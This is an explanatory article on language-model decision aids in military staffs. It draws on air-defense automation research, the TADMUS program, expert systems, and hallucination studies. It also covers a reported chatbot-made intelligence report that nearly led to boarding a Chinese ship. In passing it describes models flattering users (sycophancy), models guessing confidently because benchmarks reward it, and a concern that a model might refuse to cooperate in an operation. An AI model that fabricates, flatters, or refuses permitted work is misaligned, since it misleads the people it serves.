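# Language-Model Decision Aids in Military Staffs and the Lessons of Air-Defense Automation

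## How does a language-model staff assistant differ from an air-defense aid?

A military decision aid is a computer system that helps people judge a situation or choose what to do about it. Air-defense crews have used such aids for decades. Their software sorts the objects on a radar screen into friend and foe, and a person decides whether to fire. A newer kind of aid serves the staff, the officers who collect reports, draft plans and brief a commander. A language-model staff assistant is a language model (the type of software behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude) that a military staff uses to summarize, assess, plan or draft. Psychologists and engineers know a good deal about the mistakes people make with radar consoles. How much of that knowledge applies to a staff assistant depends on how similar the two aids are, and they are less similar than the shared name "decision aid" suggests.

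### The crew and its console

In supervisory control, a person monitors and directs an automated system that does the work itself. A standard example is the crew of a Patriot battery, a US Army missile system for shooting down aircraft and other missiles. The radar detects an object repeatedly, and software joins the detections into a track, which is a running record of the object's position, height, speed and heading. Rules then classify the track. An object that falls steeply at several times the speed of sound fits the profile of a ballistic missile, unlike one that cruises along an agreed air corridor. The system also sends out a coded challenge, called "identification friend or foe", which the equipment on friendly aircraft should answer. According to MIT Technology Review, the computers' conclusions appear as icons on a screen at the control station. The operator accepts the classification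 or overrides it. The level of automation, meaning how much of the task the machine does and how much authority the person keeps, determines whether the system waits for the operator's consent or fires unless the operator objects.

An override is useful only if the operator has a picture of the sky that does not come from the icon on the screen, and building that picture takes practice. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot control officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of their skills for following everything else in the air had "atrophied".

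Researchers score the aid and the person separately. The aid scores a hit when it raises an alarm for a real threat, such as a hostile missile, and a false alarm when it raises one for something harmless, such as a friendly jet on its way home. Designers can make the aid more sensitive to get more hits, but this also produces more false alarms. Because friendly aircraft usually far outnumber missiles, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than hits. Suppose a hypothetical console flags 99% of threats and 2% of everything else, and one track in 500 is hostile. It will raise about ten false alarms for its one hit, so an operator who sees a hostile icon has good reason to doubt it.

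Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output in place of one's own search and judgment. An operator shows it when he sees a hostile icon and doesn't check the track's height and speed. It can lead to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice, as when the console labels a friendly jet as a missile and the operator fires. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the aid gave no warning, as when the console doesn't flag a cruise missile and the operator lets it pass. The aid's mistake is separate from the person's, so a false alarm leads to a commission error only if somebody acts on it.

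In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misidentified and shot down one British and one American fighter, killing three airmen, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon advisory panel found that the Patriots had too much autonomy, that this had probably contributed to the losses, and that the operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The case has led writers on military AI to this research ever since. One of them is Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to *Patriot Wars* (2017), a report by the Army engineering psychologist John Hawley for CNAS, a Washington think tank. Scharre argues in the preface that a military about to field more sophisticated autonomous systems can draw on decades of experience with older ones.

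### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the computation again, and so on until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each one conditional on the request and on everything before it:

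P(x₁, x₂, … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

No term in that product represents whether the sentence is true. True sentences often have a high probability because the training text or the documents at hand make them likely, but a false sentence phrased like an ordinary intelligence report can have one too.

Choosing the next token at each step is called sampling. Suppose the text so far is "The convoy halted at the", and the model gives "bridge" 60%, "river" 30% and "airfield" 10%. If the software samples in proportion to those probabilities, one run in ten will put the convoy at the airfield, and the rest of the paragraph will build on that. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the odds. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, the three options become roughly 78%,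 20% and 2%. A low temperature makes answers more consistent, but it doesn't make them more accurate if the most probable token is wrong.

The probabilities themselves come from training. In the first and largest stage, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. That yields a fluent continuer of documents and a rather poor assistant. Developers therefore add training on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the one they like better, and a second model learns to give each answer a score r that reproduces their choices, commonly through the formula

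P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The developer then tunes the language model toward answers with high scores. The scores measure what the raters liked, so they reflect accuracy only as far as the raters could check it. A rater with only a minute can judge tone and layout far more easily than the position of a convoy. Newer models also train on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, but a recommendation to a brigade commander can rarely be checked in this way.

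The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once, counting the request, any documents and the answer so far. A report outside the window has no effect on the answer. A headquarters has far more documents than fit, so most assistants rely on retrieval, in which software searches for passages that resemble the request and adds the best matches to the window. The Gemini version on the Pentagon's own portal checks its answers against stored Google search results in this way, which the Pentagon presented as a guard against hallucination, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Some service members objected that the search results, which are included by default, could contaminate the answers. Retrieval makes it more likely that the right passage is in the window, but the answer may still contradict that passage, and the search can also supply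 a bad source.

### From documents to briefing

In an invented case that follows the usual steps, an intelligence officer at a brigade headquarters types "summarize the last 24 hours and recommend a response". Overnight the brigade received 400 items, including patrol logs, drone observations, intercepts, weather reports and messages from the neighboring unit. The search software ranks them against the request and passes the top 60 to the model, along with standing instructions that the officer has probably never seen. One patrol log reports trucks with bridging equipment near a river, but it identifies them by type number and never uses the word "bridge", so the software ranks it 75th and doesn't pass it to the model.

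The model then generates a summary, token by token. It compresses 60 items into eight sentences, so it has to leave some material out. A summary omission is a fact that matters and is in the reporting but missing from the summary. A fabrication is anything the summary presents as fact that none of the items supports. The model next recommends reinforcing the northern road. It conditions every token after the summary on text that includes the summary, so a mistake there can become a premise of the plan. The model also produces a rationale, the reasons in prose for its recommendation, by the same next-token prediction.

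The officer tidies the model's wording, drops two sentences and pastes the rest into slides. At seven the officer gives the commander a ten-minute briefing. Nothing on the slides shows which judgments came from the model, whereas the icon on the Patriot screen at least shows the operator that a particular judgment came from a machine.

### Where the comparison breaks

An air-defense console gives each track one of a handful of labels, only one of which is right, so a test team can replay thousands of recorded tracks and count hits and false alarms. A 500-word briefing is harder to score because it can be wrong in several ways. It can have the right town but the wrong hour, place a real unit somewhere it left yesterday, or make a foolish recommendation from correct facts. Someone has to decide what counts as one error and how much each kind matters before anyone can measure an error rate.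 The two human errors transfer more easily. A commander who adopts a wrong recommendation makes a commission error, and a staff that leaves the river unwatched because the summary did not mention the trucks makes an omission error.

The staff officer is better off than the radar operator in two respects. He can open the patrol log, while a radar operator sees only what the sensors and software pass on and cannot go and look at the object. He also has more time, often hours where an air-defense crew may have seconds. But reading the sources uses up the time that the assistant saves. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November 2026 that a tool his team had built for spot reports cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. This is the builder's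 own claim, and it concerns only speed. An officer who then spent ten minutes on checks would lose more than half of the time saved, and the temptation to skip them in a busy operations center must be strong.

The two kinds of aid differ most in stability. Fixed classification rules give the same icon for the same track data until somebody changes the software, so crews can learn how the console behaves. A language model can answer the same request differently because of sampling, and rewording a question without changing its meaning can also change the answer. The product also changes while people are using it. Grok, one of the models now available to US forces, has "auto", "fast" and "expert" modes, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* that Pentagon personnel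 had by this year built 100,000 agents, programs in which a model carries out a task with some independence. Testing the underlying model gives limited assurance about any one agent.

### Who uses them in late 2026

Since December 2025, the Pentagon has offered commercial language models to its roughly 3 million personnel through a portal called GenAI.mil. According to Harper, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said on September 22, 2026 that 1.7 million of them had used it and that about half a million did so nearly every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed a larger figure to a top official. A single week cannot have had more users than the total since launch, so either Mazol's number was out of date (ExecutiveGov had given the same 1.7 million three weeks earlier) or the officials were counting different things.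 Much of this use is office work. BGR found that early users praised the portal for memos, slides and award paperwork, and that some doubted it could do much more.

Three suppliers remain on the portal. Google's Gemini came first, and on August 31 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok, all for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic's Claude was also supposed to join. The company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and against use in lethal autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes and in March declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A California court ruled for Anthropic in August, but on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld an exclusion under a separate statute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies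 Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation. Anthropic has challenged that decision, and the exclusion was still in force in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

Classified work is a separate market. Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May 1 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. Mazol said in September that frontier models would spread to the secret and top-secret networks.

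The Maven Smart System is closer to the fighting. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* describes Palantir's software as combining sensor and intelligence feeds in one interface, where users identify targets, weigh responses and follow the results. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven's users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran began. These figures count Maven users, who do not necessarily consult a language model. In October, the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Maven is a mixed case because it combines software that finds and classifies objects, much as an air-defense system does, with generative tools that Hetrick's task force and others build on top.

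In April, CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis announced that the agency had produced its first intelligence report without human involvement, and that "AI co-workers" would be part of all its analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that their tasks will include drafting assessments, spotting trends and verifying findings, while people will still make the important decisions. Verification is a surprising task to include, because a language model would then help catch errors in reports that a language model may have drafted.

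## Had earlier research on decision aids foreseen any of these failures?

Researchers had foreseen some of them, though mostly outside air defense. In the 1980s and 1990s, they worked on computers that advised pilots, medical technologists and doctors by proposing plans and giving reasons, as a staff assistant does. Studies of air-defense crews dealt mainly with alarms, track classifications and levels of automation rather than plans or arguments, so they contained little warning of a staff assistant's troubles. A US Navy research program on how officers make sense of an ambiguous track came closer to the staff's problem than the rest of the air-defense work.

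### The Navy's display of evidence for and against

In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, but crewmen had reported that it was descending. A year earlier the frigate USS Stark had failed to defend itself against an Iraqi aircraft, and 37 sailors died. According to McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, the two incidents led to Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a program sponsored by the Office of Naval Research.

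The TADMUS researchers first tested experienced officers in simulated coastal operations. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) concluded in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that the existing systems served the officers poorly. Most of the errors were failures to take defensive measures or to carry out steps that the rules of engagement required.

The team then built a prototype display for a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe its six modules. The three in the upper half supported a quick decision to shoot or hold fire:

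- a summary of the selected track's current data
- a graph of its past speed, height, course and range, which spared the officer from remembering earlier values
- a set of bars showing the earliest and latest range at which each planned response would work

The lower half was for slower thought. One module ranked all the contacts by priority, and another compared a track with typical values for threats and non-threats. "Basis for Assessment" showed whether the system assessed the track as a threat or non-threat, and sorted the supporting information under three headings: evidence for, evidence against, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept the assessment. In a hypothetical case, an aircraft flies toward the ship and does not answer radio warnings, which is evidence that it is a threat. It is also inside a civilian air corridor, which is evidence against. To call it harmless,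 the officer has to assume that the pilot is listening on another frequency, and the display shows that assumption.

The designers chose this layout because of how people handle contradictory data. People tend to build a story that explains the data. They form a few hypotheses early and find it hard to add more, even when later data contradict the first ones. Hutchins and colleagues cite a study in which Navy personnel with air-defense training showed confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence that fits what one already believes. The designers hoped that listing counter-evidence would weaken that habit and prevent attacks on friendly aircraft. They also let officers call up the raw data on any contact, because officers who tried earlier versions had asked for it.

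Hutchins and colleagues report that the prototype significantly improved the decisions of experienced officers. They give no figures, and they were judging their own design. The result covers all six modules together, so it can't show that the evidence module caused the improvement. Officers remarked that the track summary was much easier to read than what they were used to, and better labels alone may have helped.

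### When the computer proposes a plan first

The TADMUS display assessed tracks and reminded officers of planned responses, but it did not draft new plans. The best early evidence about computers that do comes from airline pilots. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 pilots a planning computer and four simulated flights that ran into bad weather. Ten pilots had to sketch each new route themselves, while the computer worked out fuel and arrival time. Ten others could also set limits on turbulence and rain and request the shortest route within those limits. The remaining ten had all of these tools, and the computer also put a suggested route on their map as soon as each scenario opened.

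In the first case, all 30 pilots passed north of a storm. Nine of the ten in each group with computer-made routes chose the computer's version of that route, compared with two of the ten who sketched their own. Most of the sketchers kept farther from the storm. Drawing the route leg by leg made them zoom in on the point where it passed close to the bad weather, and some then wondered aloud whether the forecast was right. Four sketchers also drew routes on both sides of the storm, which none of the other 20 pilots did. The computer's route was reasonable, so its influence did no harm. In the second case its influence helped. All ten pilots with an automatic suggestion went north, while four sketchers turned south into headwinds and burned about 3% more fuel.

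The researchers had chosen the third case because the computer would get it wrong. Its software treated the weather forecast as certain. For a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it suggested passing between two severe thunderstorms that could well merge. One sketcher chose that route, as did three pilots who could request routes and four who received the suggestion automatically.

Layton and colleagues end by warning that a design can "induce" 40% of pilots to select a poor plan. That wording is too strong, because one pilot in ten picked the same route without any suggestion. They also report no significance test for the difference. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups, gives about a 30% chance of a gap at least as wide as four pilots against one if the design had no effect.

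The pilots' reasoning is better evidence than the count. Nine of the ten with an automatic suggestion worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five sketchers and three of the pilots who could request routes, so they were hardly accepting the computer's answer blindly. Several of them found a safer western route but rejected it solely because it had moderate turbulence near the end. They then returned to the computer's route without considering what would happen if the forecast around it was wrong. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

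Psychologists call the influence of a first answer on later judgment "anchoring." The pilots' behavior suggests that telling a staff to "consider alternatives" does little to prevent it, since people can consider an alternative and still hold it to a stricter standard than the plan they saw first.

Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer offer the best route in each direction, so that the pilot had to compare them. They also warned that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one. The same problem would arise at the brigade headquarters whose search software missed the trucks with bridging equipment. A language model can write three courses of action as easily as one, but if all three rely on a summary that omits the trucks, none will include guarding the river.

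### Letting the person go first

Software can also wait to contribute until the user has thought about the problem. Irandoust (2006), in a report for Canada's defence research agency, describes critiquing systems, or critics, which critique a user's partial or finished solution to a problem. A critic can operate with limited knowledge.

Guerlain, Smith and Obradovich (2020), in a 1990s article that its journal later put online, compared the two roles in a pilot study with 32 certified medical technologists. In one version, the computer completed parts of the analysis when asked. In the other, the technologist did the analysis and the computer criticized it along the way. The first version led to 29% more errors than the second. That figure is relative, so it doesn't show how many errors were made, and a pilot study can't settle the matter. But the result is consistent with the flight-planning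 results, even though the profession and task were different.

An officer could use a language model as a critic by writing the plan himself and having the model look for faults. This would protect him from anchoring on a plan written by the model, but it would also give the model a view to agree with. A critic built from fixed rules applies the same rules whoever wrote the plan, whereas a language model is trained toward answers that people prefer and may criticize the plan less if there is any sign that the officer likes it. The technologists' results can't show how large that risk is, because their computer had no such tendency.

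### What expert systems could explain

Expert systems were programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. The best known is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford wrote in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. A typical rule used a few findings, such as a bacterium's shape and its reaction to a stain, to suggest which bacterium it might be, and included a number for the strength of the evidence. The program asked the doctor for findings and chained the rules together until it reached a recommendation.

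When the program prompted for a laboratory result, the doctor could type "why" to see the rule it was evaluating. He could also ask "how" it had reached a conclusion and see the rules that had led to it. These explanations accurately described the computation, so a doctor who thought a rule was wrong knew exactly what to dispute.

The program could not justify its rules. For example, a rule trace can display a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, along with the child's age. It can include the medical reason, that the drug stains developing teeth, only if somebody has written it into the program. Without the reason, a doctor can't judge when an exception makes sense, as it might in a life-threatening infection. A trace also could not show that a case needed a rule nobody had written.

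A language model has nearly the opposite strengths. When asked about tetracycline, it will probably mention that the drug can discolor children's teeth, and it can rephrase the explanation for a nurse or a parent. But its rationale may not describe the computation that produced the recommendation, so an officer who finds an error in the rationale may not have found what is wrong with the advice.

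Some engineers were already worried about how people would use expert systems. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods analyzed a hypothetical expert system that prompts the user for data, gives a solution and perhaps a justification, and leaves the user to accept or override the result. Woods objected that this reduces users to collecting data and filtering out bad answers. They remain responsible for the outcome, but they may stop overriding the computer altogether if doing so could have serious consequences for them. Other users may reject every solution.

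Woods also observed that very little was known about how well people spot a machine's wrong answers, or whether explanations help them do so. He and two colleagues took the subject further in a study of technicians using an expert system (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987, in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*). His question about explanations still applies to a language model's rationale, and only experiments with current models can answer it.

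### Which failures had a precedent?

Earlier research clearly foresaw **anchoring on advice**. The flight-planning study describes in detail how it happens, though its numbers are small. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between experience and performance, so seniority alone is unlikely to protect a staff officer.

Smith, McCoy and Layton described **brittle advice** in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (1997) and attributed it to designers' inability to foresee every situation in which people will use a system. An airline could have described the flight planner's weakness in one sentence, "it ignores uncertainty in the forecast", and trained pilots to watch for it, but a language model's weak points are much harder to list.

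**Invented evidence** had only a weak precedent. The older systems could be wrong if a sensor failed or a specialist supplied a bad rule. But each item on the TADMUS display came from incoming data or from a stored rule or profile, and a MYCIN explanation could cite only rules that were in the program. The nearest thing to a fabrication was the list of assumptions in "Basis for Assessment", which no sensor had reported, but the display put them under their own heading. A language model can write an assumption in the same declarative style as a patrol report, so the reader has no visual cue that it is an assumption.

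Earlier research on decision aids had hardly foreseen **agreement with the user**, or sycophancy, in which the system's conclusion moves toward the user's view. Woods quotes developers of a medical program who proposed letting doctors enter facts they considered important "even if they are not used internally". This was a rather cynical trick to make doctors feel heard, but it did not change the program's conclusion. A doctor who wanted MYCIN to agree with him would have had to change the findings he entered or the rules.

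**Dependence on wording** had no precedent in these studies. The pilots clicked on a map and chose limits from a menu, so they could not ask for the same thing in different words. In the San Antonio case, changing the limits on turbulence and rain from "none" to "light" moved the suggested route from the east to the west, but this was a different request, and a pilot could see why the answer had changed. Prompt sensitivity means that the answer changes when the wording changes but the question does not. Users of a menu-based planner get no practice in noticing this.

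## How does a false statement get into an intelligence report?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military containing a false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. A chatbot had produced the claim. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their story relies on anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the special operations headquarters concerned answered CNN's questions.

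### The Chinese ship

According to Ynetnews, which retells CNN's story, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo, into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot's answer combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo.

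Accounts differ on how the signals intelligence reached the system. Ynetnews reports that the system drew on material in government databases, whereas The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst entered it. Preventing a repeat requires knowing which is right. If the system fetched the material, its search may have picked an irrelevant intercept. If the analyst chose it, the model probably misread it.

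CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The type of chatbot may matter less than it seems, because a former senior official told CNN that internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. The uncertainty about the cargo is more serious, because without the manifest and the intercepts, an outsider can't tell whether the model fabricated a connection that no document supported or repeated a mistake already in the intelligence. CNN's sources blame the chatbot, and one of them called the report "entirely false".

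The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Schuler (2026) observes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made a flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence.

Four people told CNN that the military then prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air. Schuler and Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* say two sources reported that armed personnel were getting ready to board, while Ynetnews attributes this to all four. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's role in it and called off the boarding.

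TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that it is also unknown which checks the report had passed before it reached the operation's planners, and whether the analyst had noticed the error. The article's headline overstates the claim further, saying the report placed "nuclear arms on board" where CNN had "components".

Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate the case, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They relied on public reports and wrote of a "potential" hallucination, so their letter does not confirm the story. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that two House Democrats raised the near-miss with President Trump in late October. One of CNN's sources said similar errors had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community, but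 a single anonymous source can't establish how common they are.

### A football match that never took place

A British case is better documented because it came before Parliament. In October 2025, officials in Birmingham followed police advice and barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. The intelligence report from West Midlands Police cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place.

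The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the Home Affairs Committee that his force did not use AI, and he blamed the mistake on a Google search. In January 2026 he corrected himself in a letter to the committee, saying that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on a language model. He retired within days of sending the letter.

The police didn't catch the invented match, although anyone could have checked it against a public fixture list in a minute. Checking the cargo would have required access to the intelligence. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the force's work and found that confirmation bias had led the police to look for evidence that supported a ban. The match probably went unquestioned more because it suited their case than because it was well worded. The claim about a nuclear cargo may have gone unquestioned for the same reason,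 since it came in the middle of a war with Iran.

### Why models fabricate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces fabrication to how models learn from text and how developers score them.

A model can learn facts that follow patterns, such as the spelling of plurals, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. A model that has seen the date once or never still assigns a high probability to a date following the words "she was born on", because one nearly always does. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the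 chance that the next item will be new.

They also prove that writing true answers is harder than recognizing them. Any model that produced only valid answers could also be used to tell valid answers from invalid ones, by checking whether it gave an answer a reasonable probability. A model that does poorly on this test must therefore produce false answers, at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate on the test.

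Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a developer who tunes for these tests will end up with a model that guesses.

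They propose that tests announce a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer has to cost three points, and for 90% it has to cost nine.

OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, published an example alongside the paper. On a set of short factual questions, its model o4-mini declined to answer 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model ranks higher if only right answers count, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

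The remedy has a drawback, because an assistant that keeps replying "the documents don't settle this" is tiresome. Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that the technology already adds to the pressure on analysts to produce quickly, so some analysts would surely prefer a tool that always answers.

The argument about scoring fits the case of the Chinese ship better than the argument about birthdays. A manifest often leaves unclear what an item is for, and a model tuned to guess will name a purpose anyway. The argument about birthdays does not fit very well because it concerns facts that a model has to recall, and this analyst gave the model intelligence about the manifest.

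### Working from supplied documents

Retrieval reduces fabrication because a relevant passage makes the right tokens more probable, so the model depends less on recall. But even when every retrieved passage is accurate, the model can combine two unrelated ones. Suppose a ship's manifest lists vacuum pumps, which food packers use, and an intercept from the same week mentions equipment for a uranium enrichment plant. A model might write that the ship is carrying vacuum pumps for an enrichment plant, even though neither source links the pumps to the plant.

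*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search real legal documents before they answer, against GPT-4 working without those documents. The tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of about 200 questions, depending on the product, and GPT-4 did so for 43%. These tests date from 2024 and the products have changed since, but they show that a model can still make many errors when it has good documents to search.

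Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, publishes more recent figures on its *Hallucination Leaderboard*. It asks each model to summarize documents using only their contents, and a second model flags any summary with unsupported content. In November 2025 Vectara moved to a harder set of more than 7,000 articles, some of them very long. On that set, it flagged 3.3% of the summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. The rate was more than 10% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

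These figures need some care because the second model makes mistakes and can flag a harmless, true addition, such as the country a city is in. The articles are also tidier than a night's patrol logs. Still, Gemini 3 Pro was the newest of the four and far more capable than Flash-Lite, so a staff can't assume that its next upgrade will bring fewer fabrications. Suppliers have since released newer versions, and scores from 2025 don't apply to them.

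### Forty claims in one report

Even when a model rarely makes a false claim, a large share of its reports can contain one. Suppose a report contains 40 claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being false. The chance that all 40 are true is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so the chance of at least one false claim is about 55%. Reducing that to 5% would require an error rate of about one claim in 780.

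A rate of 2% per claim is plausible. If Gemini 3 Pro's summaries had contained eight claims each, flags on 13.6% of the summaries would correspond to about 1.8% per claim, again assuming independence.

In practice, errors probably cluster because the model bases each sentence on the ones before it. Fewer reports then contain errors, but those that do contain more of them. In the extreme case, with the same 2% average, 98% of reports would be flawless and the other 2% would be entirely false. The report on the Chinese ship looks like a case of clustering, since the reason for boarding depended on a single false statement about the cargo.

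### Why the reader doesn't notice

A Patriot operator who doubts an icon can check the track's height and speed. He may not bother, or he may misread the data under stress, as the crew of the Vincennes did. But he has both the label and the evidence in front of him, and a ballistic missile icon on a civilian jet looks odd. A false sentence in a report doesn't stand out this way, and the evidence needed to check it is in another file, which the reader may not have clearance to open.

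The format adds to the problem because readers treat it as a sign that somebody has done the work. Writing a report with the right headings and stock phrases used to require a trained person who had gone through the material, so the format was a useful clue to accuracy, though never a guarantee. A model can now supply the format in seconds, whatever the quality of the analysis. Reformatting can also remove details that would have put a reader on guard, such as the question the analyst typed or any doubt in the chatbot's first answer.

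The officers who prepared to board the ship apparently thought that they were trusting an analyst. Research on automation bias usually deals with people who know that a machine is advising them and trust it too much. Training the officers to be skeptical of AI would not have helped unless someone had told them that AI was involved. Labeling the report would be an easy improvement, though labels would soon have little effect if every report carried one.

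### Would citations have caught it?

Many assistants can attach a source to each claim so that the reader can check the claim against it. This would probably have worked for the football match, since no genuine record of it could exist. It works less well for the vacuum pumps, because both citations would lead to real documents and the reader would have to notice that neither one connects the pumps with the plant.

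Models also cite sources that do not support their claims. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions, and found serious sourcing problems in 31%. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) checked medical answers claim by claim. They found that GPT-4o's sources did not support about 30% of its statements, even when it could search the web.

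A reader who opened every source would catch many of these errors, but most readers don't. The Pew Research Center (2025) followed the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in only 1% of their visits to pages with such a summary. Intelligence analysts have much more reason to check sources than someone looking up a recipe, so they presumably do it more often, but measuring how much more often would require a study of analysts.

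Citations that readers don't open may even do harm. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but this doesn't prove that checking lowered their trust, because suspicious people may simply be more likely to check. The first result is firmer, because the researchers decided who saw citations. It suggests that adding citations to a staff's briefings could make readers more confident without making them better informed.

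Checking a few claims at random achieves little. In the report with 40 claims, an officer who checks ten and catches every error among them still leaves a 45% chance that at least one of the other 30 is false. If he checks all 40 but catches only four in five false claims, about 15% of reports will still go out with an error. It is better to start with the claims a decision depends on. In the case of the ship, the decision depended on the identity of the cargo, and officials found the error once they examined the intelligence behind that claim. Officials told CNN that the US government has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operational decisions, so whether and when anyone checks depends on the unit.

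A citation check also tests only whether the source supports the claim. The three senators cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran. If a model accurately copies a building's former use from an old map, the citation will be correct, and the reader will find the error only by checking the map's date.

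## What does a summary leave out, and how would the reader know?

Checking a briefing's claims against their sources can reveal mistakes in those claims, but it can't reveal a summary omission, because there is no claim to check. A summary omission, which is the model's mistake, can cause an omission error, which is a person's. At the invented brigade headquarters, the model left out the trucks with bridging equipment. If the staff then left the river unwatched, they would be making an omission error.

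An omission from a summary is harder to guard against than a missed track on a radar console. The console applies its rules to every track, so a screen with no alerts means that no track met them. But when a summary doesn't mention the river, the reader can't tell from the slide whether nothing happened there, the search software never passed on the patrol log, or the model received the log and left it out. An omission does no harm if an officer has already read the log.

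### Why reports drop out

Search software ranks passages higher when they resemble the request, so surprising reports tend to rank low. An officer who asks about an enemy withdrawal will get reports of trucks heading away from the front. A report of new fuel depots close to the front may matter more but rank lower, because it has little in common with the request.

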